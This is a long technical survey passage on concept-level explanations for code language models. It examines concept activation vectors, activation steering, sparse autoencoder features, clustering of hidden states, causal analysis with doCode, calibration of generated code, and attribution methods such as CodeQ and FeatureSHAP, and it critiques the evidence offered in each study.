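### Concept activation vectors

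A concept activation vector also comes from a trained classifier, but Kim and colleagues used theirs to test the output as well, as in the example of stripes and zebras. Their derivative compares the output before and after the activations move a very small distance ε along the vector *v*:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

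*C* is the concept, *k* the output of interest and *l* the layer. *f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*) is the list of activations in that layer, and *h*<sub>*l*,*k*</sub> turns them into the score for *k*.

The same procedure could apply to code. In an invented example, the concept is "a parameter comes next". A researcher collects unfinished programs whose next token is a parameter and others whose next token is a different name, then trains the classifier on the hidden states at the last position. Suppose `countCharts` is cut off after `if letter ==` and the score for `character` is 5.0. If adding 0.1 times *v* to the hidden state raises the score to 5.2, the derivative is about 2, so the score is sensitive to this direction.

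The overall score counts only the signs of the derivatives. If 80 of 100 programs have a positive derivative, the score is 0.80, whether the derivatives are near 2 or near 0.002. *CEBaB* (2022), a study of concept effects in text models, keeps the size of the derivative instead of counting signs. *α-TCAV* (2026) finds that the all-or-nothing count can give the score a large variance. Averaging over several vectors may reduce this variance, but it needs more computation and gives underconfident scores.

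This derivative is better evidence that the model uses a concept than a probe's accuracy is, because it measures how the model's own output changes. But it measures the response to an artificial change in the model's internal state, which may seldom vary in that direction when the model processes real programs.

A concept vector can also capture something that merely accompanies the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues built a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, perhaps because executives wear suits and ties. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls such vectors entangled, and adds that vectors for the same concept may have different effects in different layers. For code, "a parameter comes next" would be hard to separate from "a name comes next", because every parameter is a name. Using other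 kinds of names as counterexamples helps, but it can't remove every such association.

### Steering type predictions

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a simpler way to build a concept vector, called difference of means, which needs no classifier. It subtracts the average activations for the counterexamples from the average for the examples. Lucchetti and Guha (2024) built a similar vector for a code model in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. In activation steering, they added the vector to the hidden states and recorded the model's predictions, rather than calculating a derivative.

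The task was to predict a type annotation, such as the `str` in `character: str`, from the code around it. Lucchetti and Guha started with real Python and TypeScript files for which the code model StarCoderBase predicted the right type. They then made edits that don't change what a program does, such as renaming variables or deleting other annotations, until the model predicted the wrong type. In one Python file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.

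This gave them pairs of prompts: *x*<sup>+</sup>, which the model gets right, and *x*<sup>−</sup>, which it gets wrong. The steering vector for layer *l* is the average difference between their hidden states at the last token:

$$t_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x^+,\,x^-) \in D}\big(A_l(x^+) - A_l(x^-)\big)$$

*D* is the set of pairs, in which no type appears more than 25 times, and *A*<sub>*l*</sub> is the hidden state. They added the vectors in five neighbouring layers and tested them on edited prompts from other programs. The model had got all of these prompts wrong, so its accuracy without steering was zero. They also steered with a random vector for comparison, because any disturbance may occasionally push a model away from a wrong answer. The results below are for the one-billion-parameter version.

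| Edits | Python, steered | Python, random vector | TypeScript, steered | TypeScript, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Remove annotations | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Rename variables | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| All edits | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

For renamed types, this is strong evidence that the model's prediction depends on what the vector changes, but for renamed variables, the vector does only slightly better than random noise. Lucchetti and Guha also report that steering is about as effective as fine-tuning, but they compared the two only for renamed types in Python, where steering works best.

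Vectors built from one language also worked on the other. TypeScript vectors corrected 85% of the Python errors from renamed types, compared with 90% for Python vectors. With all edits combined, TypeScript vectors corrected 27% and Python vectors 36%. Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model uses a shared mechanism to predict types in both languages. In their view, the edits stop the model from recognising the task, and the vector restores that ability.

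The experiment doesn't fully support that description, because the prompts in each pair differ in more than whether the model answers correctly. The prompt it gets right is also an ordinary program, while the one it gets wrong contains odd names or lacks annotations. The vector might therefore represent "this code looks normal" instead of "predict a type". That could also explain the transfer between languages, since the programs in both had the same kinds of edit. Building a vector only from edited prompts, some that the model got right and some that it got wrong, would help separate these explanations.

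The model's initial prediction was wrong for every test prompt, so the accuracies also don't measure how many correct predictions the vector would make wrong. A study of code correctness measured both how many wrong predictions were corrected and how many correct ones became wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders and code correctness

A steering vector of this kind requires someone to choose the contrast in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a long list of candidate features from the hidden states. It addresses a problem called superposition: networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so one neuron may respond both to Python syntax and to Korean text. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state *x* as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

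$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

*a*(*x*) gives the strength of each feature, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold θ to zero. The matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> holds one direction for each feature. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

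The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the hidden state, and the second counts the active features. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable concept.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) looked for features related to correct code in Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model. They gave it short Python problems from MBPP, a set of about 1,000, and counted a program as correct if it passed all three of the problem's tests. The model solved 29.9% of the problems. They recorded the model's hidden state at the end of each prompt, before it wrote any code, and searched all 26 layers for features that differed between solved and unsolved problems.

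#### Predicting errors

Tahimic and Cheng report that one feature predicts incorrect programs reliably, with an F1 score of 0.821, and propose it as an alarm for developers. But about 70.1% of the programs were wrong, so an alarm that flagged every program would do as well:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.701 \times 1}{0.701 + 1} = 0.824$$

The feature flags 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flags are wrong, almost exactly the share of wrong programs in the set. Tahimic and Cheng's feature for correct programs has a lower score, 0.504, but calling every program correct would score only 0.460. They conclude that the model represents errors better than correctness. But when each feature is compared with giving every program the same label, the results slightly favor the opposite conclusion, and neither feature is useful for warning of errors.

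#### Changing the feature

For steering, they chose a feature that was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones, with a difference of 22 percentage points. They added its direction to the hidden state:

$$x^{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha\, W_{\text{dec}}[j,:]$$

Here, *j* is the feature's number and α is the strength, which was set to 29. The intervention repaired 4.04% of the incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 programs with 299 initially correct, it would repair about 28 and break about 44, leaving fewer correct programs overall.

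One of the repairs resembles `countCharts`. The task was to count every character in a string, and the original program returned a dictionary with all the counts at zero. After steering, the model wrote a loop that counts the characters. The feature evidently affects what the model writes, even though steering with it this way does more harm than good.

Tahimic and Cheng then changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write this direction into its hidden states. This broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. However, they used only one control feature, and it came from the first layer, while the feature under study is in layer 16. Removing several equally active features from layer 16 would be a better comparison.

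The failures also suggest that the feature might represent "start writing formatted code". With the direction removed, the model wrote comments or nothing at all, instead of programs with faulty logic. Adding the direction mainly raised the scores of spaces, tabs and comment markers. A formatting feature would produce both effects, and it would be active more often when the model was about to succeed. The experiments show that the model uses the feature, but not that it represents correctness.

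Tahimic and Cheng selected one feature to represent incorrect code because it was active more often before wrong programs. However, the tokens it promotes most are variants of "eight", and steering with it made the model repeat the digit 8, so the label was unrelated to the feature's content. They acknowledge that their selection method failed in this case.

Results for ordinary text also suggest caution about steering with autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds them much more effective than an earlier evaluation did, but they still don't fully match prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that compares the two. A developer who wants a loop can usually ask for one, so steering is mainly useful here for testing which concepts the model uses.

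### Latent concept analysis

Latent concept analysis also derives concepts from the model itself, but it groups whole hidden states instead of breaking them into features. Sharma and colleagues applied it to CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

The researchers ran code from a large collection of programs through each model and recorded a hidden state for every token. They discarded tokens that occurred more than 15,000 times, such as `int` and `;`, because these would dominate the results. They then used the K-means algorithm to group the remaining tokens into 350 clusters by the similarity of their hidden states. Each occurrence of a token has its own hidden state, so the `<` in a comparison and the `<` that opens a block of PHP can belong to different clusters.

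The clusters have no names at this point. Sharma and colleagues first compared them with the syntax tree and counted a cluster *C*<sub>*e*</sub> as aligned with a syntactic label *C*<sub>*h*</sub> if at least 90% of its tokens had that label:

$$\frac{|C_e \cap C_h|}{|C_e|} \ge 0.9$$

A language model then named the clusters from their tokens and examples of the surrounding code. The tokens in some clusters share only spelling, such as variable names that end in 1. In other clusters, they share a syntactic role, as `public`, `private` and `protected` do, or a purpose, as the mathematical functions `abs`, `max`, `floor` and `pow` do.

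GPT-4o mislabelled a `<` in a type constraint as an opening bracket when it was given the tokens without the surrounding code. With better prompts, it produced labels that a single expert judged acceptable in 95.8% of cases. This is encouraging but limited evidence that people recognise the concepts, because a label can fit a list of tokens without describing why the model placed them close together.

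#### How stable are the clusters?

If the clusters reflect the meaning of code, edits that preserve meaning should leave them mostly intact. Sharma and colleagues tested this by editing the programs, clustering the tokens again and matching each old cluster with a new one. Their cluster sensitivity index is

$$\mathrm{CSI} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{|c_i \cap c'_i|}{|c_i \cup c'_i|}$$

*K* is the number of clusters, *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is a cluster before the edit and *c*′<sub>*i*</sub> is its match afterwards. An index of 0 means nothing changed. If two matched clusters have ten tokens each and share eight, their union has twelve, and the index is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33.

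The abstract gives an average of 0.288 for edits that preserve meaning. That average includes three results for fine-tuned versions of the model, which aren't edits to code, and two of the three are exactly 0. For the eleven edits alone, the average is 0.312. Renaming identifiers gives 0.325, and randomising the order of statements gives 0.469, the highest value. (Reordering statements at random doesn't always preserve meaning. In `countCharts`, moving `count = 0` below the loop would break the function.)

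An index near 0.3 means that a typical cluster changes about as much as the one in the ten-token example, though Sharma and colleagues call the clusters robust. K-means can produce different clusters from the same data if it starts from different random points. The results include no index for clustering unedited code twice, so it's unclear how much of the change comes from the edits.

The analysis shows that hidden states contain regularities, many of which people can name. It doesn't show that the model relies on them, because Sharma and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states to see whether its predictions changed. They connect the clusters to predictions by finding the input tokens with the highest attributions and looking up each token's cluster. If `<` strongly affects the model's prediction that a program is PHP, its cluster may show that it opens a PHP block. This clarifies the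 token's role for a reader, as a small user study also suggests. But the attribution measures only the token's influence, so the property that its cluster shares may have played no part in the prediction.

### Fixed and learned concepts

Grammar categories, such as the ten in ASTrust, are defined before anyone looks at the model. Programmers know most of these categories, which also allow direct comparisons between models. However, a model may divide code differently.

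Of the 350 clusters in CodeBERT's last layer, 328 align with a syntactic label, but they share only 36 labels, about nine clusters per label. For example, a parser would call both `max` and a variable named `sum1` identifiers, while the model groups mathematical functions separately from names that end in 1. Explaining the clusters by grammar would merge such groups and lose a difference that might matter to a programmer.

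Other models match the grammar less well. In the last layer of UniXcoder, only 96 of 350 clusters align, compared with 274 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to label syntax, the number of aligned clusters rose to 341, but it fell to 295 when they fine-tuned the model to recognise programming languages. Earlier layers generally align better, so UniXcoder may still represent syntax before its last layer. Even so, one set of categories can't suit every model and layer equally well.

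Learned concepts can capture distinctions that the grammar doesn't make, but they may have no clear name. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) notes that clustering doesn't label the concepts it finds, so people have to inspect them. Sharma and colleagues couldn't assign a clear role to 21 clusters in CodeBERT. Some may combine several properties, such as control flow and error handling, in a way that programmers have no single word for. Others may be accidents of the clustering, and the two are hard to tell apart without an experiment that changes the hidden states. Even a clear name can be wrong, as with the supposed feature for incorrect code.

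Some methods combine internal evidence with fixed categories. *PROTOCODE* (Bodla and Yang, 2025) adds example solutions to a prompt and estimates how strongly they influence each token of the generated code. The estimate uses gradients of the similarity between the model's representations of the examples and those of the tokens. *PROTOCODE* then combines the scores along the syntax tree and reports them for categories such as Iterations and Data Structures, much as ASTrust does with probabilities. A developer might learn that the examples mostly affected the loops.

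The examples also improved the code slightly, raising the share of MBPP problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B solved within ten attempts from 11.6% to 12.2%. This supports the choice of examples but doesn't test whether the influence scores are right. The categories have the same limitation as those in ASTrust, since they come from the grammar and not from the model.

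## Whether a concept-level explanation must match the model's computation

ASTrust scores a parameter list whether or not the model represents parameter lists internally. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the score a bad explanation or just a limited one.

On the stricter view, an explanation has to identify what produced the output. Rudin would call anything less a summary of predictions. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) state this requirement in causal terms in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*. If a code model predicts less accurately when the prompt contains buggy code, they argue, the bugs explain the drop in accuracy only if they cause it. The correlation alone isn't enough, because a third factor, such as the length of the code, may affect both the bugs and the accuracy.

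On the other view, a summary of a model's outputs can be valid as long as nobody claims that it describes more than the outputs. A 70% forecast of rain is reliable if it rains on 70% of the days that get that forecast, and people can use it without knowing how the weather model works. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros et al., 2024) applies the same standard to generated code. With a reliable confidence score, a team could review high-scoring code lightly and reject low-scoring code, regardless of how the model computes its output.

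The second view seems right, but anyone who gives up the claim about the computation still has to show that low scores are associated with errors. The ASTrust paper offers its scores as a guide to which parts of the code may be wrong, but it also makes the claim about the computation, concluding that its explanations "are indeed representing the syntax learning mechanisms of LLMs". The evidence for that claim is a causal study using doCode, which Palacio and colleagues introduced in 2023.

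### How doCode looks for causes

doCode has four steps. Researchers first draw a causal diagram with a treatment *T* (such as buggy or fixed code), an outcome *Y* (such as the model's prediction error) and confounders *Z*, which affect both. They then work out from the diagram what they have to calculate. In the simplest case this is the standard adjustment formula:

$$P(Y \mid do(T=t)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid T=t, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

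*do*(*T* = *t*) means that someone sets the treatment to *t*, rather than observing cases where it has that value. The third step estimates the average treatment effect. For two treatments, this is the difference between their average outcomes. For a continuous treatment, doCode uses linear regression.

In an invented example, bugs have no effect on a model's error, which is 1.0 on every short function and 2.0 on every long one. If 80% of the buggy functions are long but only 20% of the fixed ones are, the average error is 1.8 on buggy functions and 1.2 on fixed ones. The difference of 0.6 comes from length, so comparing buggy and fixed functions within each length group gives a difference of zero.

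In the last step, the researchers try to refute the estimate. They add a random variable to the diagram, remove part of the data, simulate a confounder they failed to measure, or run a placebo test, which replaces the treatment with random numbers. The effect should disappear in the placebo test and stay about the same when they add a random variable or remove some data.

Palacio and colleagues applied the method to ten models. One GPT-2 model's error seemed to differ between buggy and fixed code (Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.67), but the average treatment effect was only about −0.0002. The error had a correlation of about 0.87 with the number of tokens in a function. Palacio and colleagues conclude that the association with bugs is spurious and that length may explain it. They also found that models with more layers predicted better, but the estimated effect of the number of layers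 was close to zero.

The bug example supports this conclusion less well than it seems to. A Jensen–Shannon distance compares whole distributions, whereas the treatment effect compares averages, and two distributions can have different shapes but the same average without any confounder. The paper's error formula also sums the loss over all tokens, so if the software did this too, longer functions had larger errors just because they contained more tokens.

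Still, the question itself makes sense, because a researcher can fix a bug or delete a comment and run the model again. In the ASTrust study, by contrast, nobody can set the treatment directly.

### ASTrust's causal study

Palacio and colleagues took the model's predicted probability for a syntax element as the treatment and the model's learning error on the snippet as the outcome. The four confounders are the snippet's token count, the number of nodes in its syntax tree, the tree's depth, and cyclomatic complexity, a measure of how many paths a program can take. They estimated effects for 14 syntax elements in the weakest and strongest of their twelve models. The table shows eight of these elements.

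| Syntax element | GPT-Neo 125M | CodeGen 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | −1.78 | −2.89 |
| Closing parenthesis | −0.85 | −1.49 |
| String | −0.36 | −0.55 |
| If-statement | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| For-statement | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Comparison operator | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Condition in a comprehension | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Lambda | 0.20 | 0.06 |

If these are regression coefficients, as doCode's usual procedure implies, a rise of 0.1 in the weaker model's score for identifiers goes with a fall of about 0.18 in its learning error. Palacio and colleagues infer that the better a model predicts a syntax category, the lower its learning error. They also checked the causal diagram with the placebo test.

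The difficulty is that the treatment and the outcome come from the same numbers. Learning error here means cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

ASTrust's scores are averages or medians of the same *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. If a model gives the tokens of `if letter == character` the probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the average for the two identifiers is 0.65 and the loss is 0.28. Raising the probability of `character` to 0.8 raises the identifier average to 0.80 and lowers the loss to 0.16. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the model has learned what an identifier is, and made-up numbers between 0 and 1 would produce the same relation between score and loss.

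Controlling for length and complexity doesn't rule out that the effect comes from the formula, since the arithmetic is the same for snippets of equal length and complexity. The placebo test doesn't rule this out either. It uses random numbers, which have no arithmetical connection with the loss, so their effect will be near zero even if the original effect comes entirely from the formula.

The formula also suggests why identifiers have the largest effect. A category contributes more to the loss when it has many tokens with low probabilities, as identifiers do. A lambda contributes few tokens, so the rest of the snippet can outweigh them and even reverse the sign of the effect. Palacio and colleagues say they expected the positive effect of lambda for GPT-Neo because models trained on ordinary text have not been fine-tuned on code with lambdas. But the effect is also positive, at 0.06, for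 the model trained on Python.

The study also can't confirm that the token probabilities are well calibrated, although it is supposed to. If someone altered a model's output layer to make the model far too confident, its loss would still be the average negative logarithm of its probabilities, and the effects would still tend to be negative.

Taking an average or median over a syntax element discards some information, but the correlation of −0.80 between the identifier score and the stronger model's loss shows that much of the information remains. Developers could also use the figures to see where a model's loss is concentrated and decide which kind of token to work on first. Showing that the scores are related to errors in code would require an outcome that isn't calculated from token probabilities, such as whether the program passes its tests.

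### Calibration and errors in code

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Palacio and colleagues state that their explanations depend on the model being calibrated. They cite Spiess and colleagues for the finding that code models tend to be well calibrated on code completion, but that finding depends on what counts as a correct completion.

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2-16B. For single tokens, Codex was well calibrated, meaning that the share of its predictions that matched the original program was close to the probability it assigned them. Spiess and colleagues expected this because models are trained to predict the next token of existing text. ASTrust's global scores measure how well a model predicts human-written code, so the token-level result supports that use reasonably well.

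A developer usually wants to know whether the code works. To test this, Spiess and colleagues took 1,988 functions from 50 open-source Python projects, had the models complete a line in each, and ran the projects' own tests. GPT-3.5's completions passed 33% of the time. Of the lines with an average token probability above 90%, only 52% passed. One line that failed, which filters a list of jobs by tag, had an average probability of 91%.

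Matching the original is a different standard from passing the tests. About half of the lines that passed were not identical to the original, and 6.89% of the identical lines failed because some tests gave different results depending on network conditions or the order the tests ran in.

Spiess and colleagues measure calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts the lines into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and pass rate, with larger groups counting for more. The measure has a serious weakness. A program that gave every line a confidence of 33% would have an error of about zero, although it would be no help in choosing which lines to check. They therefore also use the Brier score, *B*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), and compare it with the score of such a constant guess:

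$$\text{Skill} = \frac{B_{\text{constant}} - B_{\text{model}}}{B_{\text{constant}}}$$

A perfect score is 1, and a negative score means doing worse than always guessing 33%. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on line completion before and after Platt scaling, which uses known test results to fit a curve from confidence to the chance of passing.

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Skill | Skill after scaling |
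|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the token probabilities | 0.46 | −0.87 | 0.08 |
| Product of the token probabilities | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.07 |
| Number the model gives when asked | 0.42 | −0.92 | 0.00 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the code is correct | 0.16 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The first row is the closest to ASTrust's scores. Such an average is far too high if read as the chance that code will work. However, a skill of 0.08 after scaling means that lines with higher averages passed somewhat more often. The gain is small, though Germany's weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast. The averages therefore give some support for checking low-scoring lines first, but none for claiming that a line is 90% likely to work.

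Even the weaker claim needs separate evidence for each task. For whole functions in the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-3.5's average probability had no skill after scaling (−0.02), while the product of the probabilities reached 0.15. On single-line repairs, scaling brought little or no improvement for any measure. A curve fitted to line completions lowered the average skill on whole functions from 0.12 to −1.28. Spiess and colleagues scored whole lines and functions rather than syntax-tree nodes, so we can't infer from their results whether a low score on a parameter list indicates an error there.

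All three models are old, and the GPT-3.5 version was already tuned to follow instructions. Their figures shouldn't be applied to current models, since further training can change how probabilities relate to correctness. Some models also write out their reasoning before the code. If that reasoning includes a plan to compare each letter with `string`, the model may then write `letter == string` with a probability near 1. That probability would reflect how closely the code follows the plan, not whether the plan is right. A team that wants to use such scores would have to compare them with test results for its own model and kind of task.

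### Attention weights and the computation

Methods that expose a model's mechanisms can still give unfaithful explanations, even though they look inside the model. Attention weights, for example, are part of the computation, and studies such as the one by Rishab Sharma and colleagues use them to identify which kinds of token matter. But Khati and colleagues consider attention unreliable for this purpose. They say it showed early promise, but cite later work that found it doesn't accurately represent a model's internal logic.

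A large attention weight doesn't always mean a large influence, because a head multiplies each weight by the value at that position. Suppose the values are single numbers, and a head gives `string` a weight of 0.9 and `character` a weight of 0.1. If the value for `string` is 0.1 and the value for `character` is 5, then `string` contributes 0.09 and `character` contributes 0.50, more than five times as much. Later layers can amplify or cancel what this head adds. In those layers, the hidden state at the position of `character` also contains information from earlier tokens, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on the word alone.

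Both sides of the dispute can therefore be partly right. This head did put 90% of its attention weight on `string`, and such facts can be useful. For example, Wan and colleagues recovered part of the syntax tree from attention patterns, which shows that the patterns contain syntactic structure. But the 90% weight doesn't show that `string` was the main reason for the prediction. To support that claim, a researcher would have to change the head's attention weights and find that the model becomes less likely to predict the same token.

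### CodeQ's claim to be faithful by design

Khati and colleagues argue that CodeQ's rationales are "faithful" by design because the search selects tokens that are enough to preserve the model's prediction. They add that methods that change the input, such as LIME and SHAP, can't guarantee faithfulness.

The guarantee holds only for the model that Khati and colleagues fine-tuned for the search. Even if the fine-tuned model predicts `character` from `character` and `==` alone, the original might predict something else from those two tokens. Fine-tuning could also have changed which tokens the model relies on when given the whole prompt, because training with half the tokens missing favors spreading reliance over several tokens.

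A direct check would be to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same complete prompts, compare their predictions, and then give each rationale to the original model. Frequent agreement would make the rationales better evidence about the original model, though that model may fail on some rationales just because they are incomplete. The problem disappears if a team deploys the fine-tuned model, because the rationales then describe the model that developers use.

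With any model, a set of tokens can also be sufficient for a prediction without being what the model used. Suppose a comment above `countCharts` also mentions `character`. The parameter and the comment may each be enough to produce the prediction. The search returns one of them, but given the whole prompt, the model may rely on the other or on both. Removing the rationale's tokens from the full prompt would help, because if the model still writes `character`, it didn't need them.

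Translating a token into the category "identifier" suggests that the token's role influenced the prediction, although its spelling might have mattered more. Renaming the parameter from `character` to `symbol` would help to separate the two. A model that uses the parameter's role should then write `letter == symbol`, while a model that relies on the usual spelling might still write `character`. CodeQ's tables of categories can't distinguish these cases.

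### FeatureSHAP and irrelevant sentences

To test FeatureSHAP's validity, Vitale and colleagues inserted a feature that made no difference to the output and checked whether its attribution was close to zero.

In the easier version, the insertion was one of 20 nonsensical sentences, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. In the harder version, it was a feature from another task in the same benchmark. Each insertion was about as long as the prompt's other features and appeared at a random position. Vitale and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the model produced exactly the same text with and without the insertion.

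They compared FeatureSHAP with random scores, with TokenSHAP (adding up the scores of the inserted tokens) and, in the harder version, with GPT-5-mini, which received the prompt, the output and the list of features and had to divide a total score of 1 among the features. The table gives the average score of the inserted feature in the harder version.

| Task and model | Cases | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
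|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Summarisation, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 143 | 0.017 | 0.049 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Summarisation, GPT-4.1-nano | 148 | 0.035 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 for every model and task in both versions. With nonsensical sentences, its averages ranged from 0.010 to 0.029 for code generation and from 0.017 to 0.049 for summarisation, again well below TokenSHAP's.

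Part of this success follows from how Vitale and colleagues chose the cases. Removing the inserted sentence from the full prompt restores the original prompt, and they kept only cases where both prompts give the same output. With *v* as the similarity to that output, the comparison must come out as

$$v(\text{all features}) - v(\text{all except the insertion}) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

If FeatureSHAP removes one feature at a time, as its experimental settings suggest, this is the only comparison used to score the inserted sentence, and a score of zero is guaranteed if the model's output doesn't vary between runs. With exact Shapley values, this comparison has a weight of only 1/*n* for *n* features, or one eighth in a prompt with eight. The other comparisons use incomplete prompts, where even a sentence about zebras may change the model's output. The test is then harder to pass, but a score above zero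 wouldn't necessarily be a mistake, because the sentence would have had a real effect on the output for some of the prompts included in the Shapley formula.

The selection also leaves out most prompts. For code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, 127 of the 1,140 tasks remained in the easier version and 54 in the harder one. Vitale and colleagues had excluded about 13% of the tasks for having too many features. In most of the other omitted tasks, an irrelevant sentence changed at least the wording of the code. Those cases would be informative too, because the sentence affected the output and a faithful method should assign it some importance.

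Vitale and colleagues describe low scores for irrelevant features as "necessary but not sufficient" for correct attributions. The results for GPT-5-mini show that a method can give irrelevant features low scores without measuring anything about the model it is supposed to explain. On code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-mini did about as well as FeatureSHAP (the difference wasn't statistically significant), even though it never ran GPT-4.1-nano on an altered prompt. As Vitale and colleagues point out, GPT-5-mini can recognise that a sentence doesn't fit its surroundings.

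A complementary test would insert a requirement that changes the output in a known way, such as returning −1 for an empty string. A method that scored this requirement near zero would fail, even if it also scored every irrelevant mention of zebras near zero. The test would also show whether CodeBLEU is too coarse to detect small but important changes.

Vitale and colleagues also asked survey participants to rate how faithful the attributions were. The participants compared the highlighted features with their own view of what mattered. They couldn't see what the model had used, so their ratings measure plausibility.

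### When attribution methods disagree

FeatureSHAP and TokenSHAP both estimate Shapley values, but in the table above they give the same insertions average scores of 0.025 and 0.107. They divide the prompt into different pieces and use different measures of similarity. TokenSHAP also adds up the scores of many tokens to score a sentence, so small errors can accumulate. A developer who saw only one of these numbers could not tell how much it depends on such choices.

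Explanation methods can disagree and still all be accurate. When a prompt states the same requirement twice, exact Shapley values split the credit between the two statements because they divide up a joint effect. Removing one statement at a time gives both a score of zero because the other statement is still there. A search for the smallest sufficient set, like CodeQ's, returns only one statement because one is enough.

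The conflict is more serious when two methods are meant to measure the same quantity. If FeatureSHAP assigns 60% to a requirement on one run and 20% on the next because GPT-4.1-mini split the prompt differently, neither figure is reliable evidence of how much that requirement mattered. Two methods can also agree and still both be misleading, for example if both delete text and the model reacts strangely to incomplete prompts.

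### A model's own reasons

A developer can also ask a model why it wrote `letter == character`. The answer will use concepts programmers know, and no syntax tree or attribution method is needed. But the model generates this answer in a separate computation from the one that produced the code. Like the step-by-step explanations Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss, the answer can be convincing without being faithful.

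The calibration study gives an example of a poor self-report, though of confidence rather than reasons. Spiess and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to state its confidence in a completed line as a number. Those numbers had no skill in predicting whether the line was correct, even after scaling, while the average of the model's token probabilities for the same lines had some. The output probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that the stated confidence did not.

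The form of the question also mattered. When GPT-3.5 was asked whether its code for whole functions in HumanEval was correct, the probability it gave to "true" (counting only the answers "true" and "false") had a skill of 0.14 after scaling, compared with −0.05 for the confidence it stated as a number. Spiess and colleagues also found that adding examples to the prompt raised the skill of GPT-3.5's self-assessment on line completion from 0 to 0.15. Changing the prompt can therefore improve self-reports, but they still need checking against other evidence.

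GPT-5-mini's performance in the FeatureSHAP test suggests why written reasons can be persuasive. A language model can judge which parts of a prompt ought to matter by reading the prompt and the code. A model that explains its own output can do the same, and its answer will often be right because sensible code usually depends on those parts. But the cases that matter to a reviewer are those where the code doesn't depend on them.

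Reversing the parameters of `countCharts`, for example, can refute a model's stated reason but can't confirm it. If the model still writes `letter == character` after the reversal, it isn't just picking the last parameter, but it may tend to pair the words "letter" and "character". Renaming the parameters would test that.

### Matching the test to the claim

An explanation must match the model's computation if it makes a claim about that computation. A claim about where errors are likely needs different evidence, and a method can support one kind of claim without supporting the other. For each kind, the table gives a suitable test and a result that would count against the claim.

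| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a low score is more likely to be wrong | Compare scores with test results for the same model and task | Low-scoring code fails no more often than the rest |
| A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the code works | Run the tests for code with scores near 0.9 | The pass rate is far from 90%, as with GPT-3.5's line completions |
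| The model predicts loops better than parameter lists | Score new code, with both the mean and the median | The order changes with the code or the averaging rule |
| Bugs in the prompt make predictions worse | Fix only the bugs and run the model again | The error stays the same |
| This requirement affected the output | Remove or reword it several times in the full prompt | The output changes no more than it does after a harmless rewording |
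| These tokens were enough for the prediction | Give only these tokens to the model that developers use | The model predicts something else |
| The model uses the concept of a parameter | Alter the internal feature and compare with similar control features | The prediction changes no more than with the controls |
| The model's stated reason is the real one | Change what the reason mentions, then change the likely alternatives | The output follows an alternative and not the stated reason |

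## Whether concept-level explanations help developers judge code

ASTrust, CodeQ and FeatureSHAP are based on the expectation that developers will get more from an explanation about loops, parameters or requirements than from one about fragments such as `acter`. Three outcomes could count as evidence for this. Suppose a programmer receives a version of `countCharts` with the faulty comparison `letter == string` and a coloured syntax tree. She may like the tree. She may understand the model better, which a researcher could check by asking her to predict what it would write if someone renamed the parameters. Or she may judge the code better, by rejecting this version and accepting one that compares `letter` with `character`.

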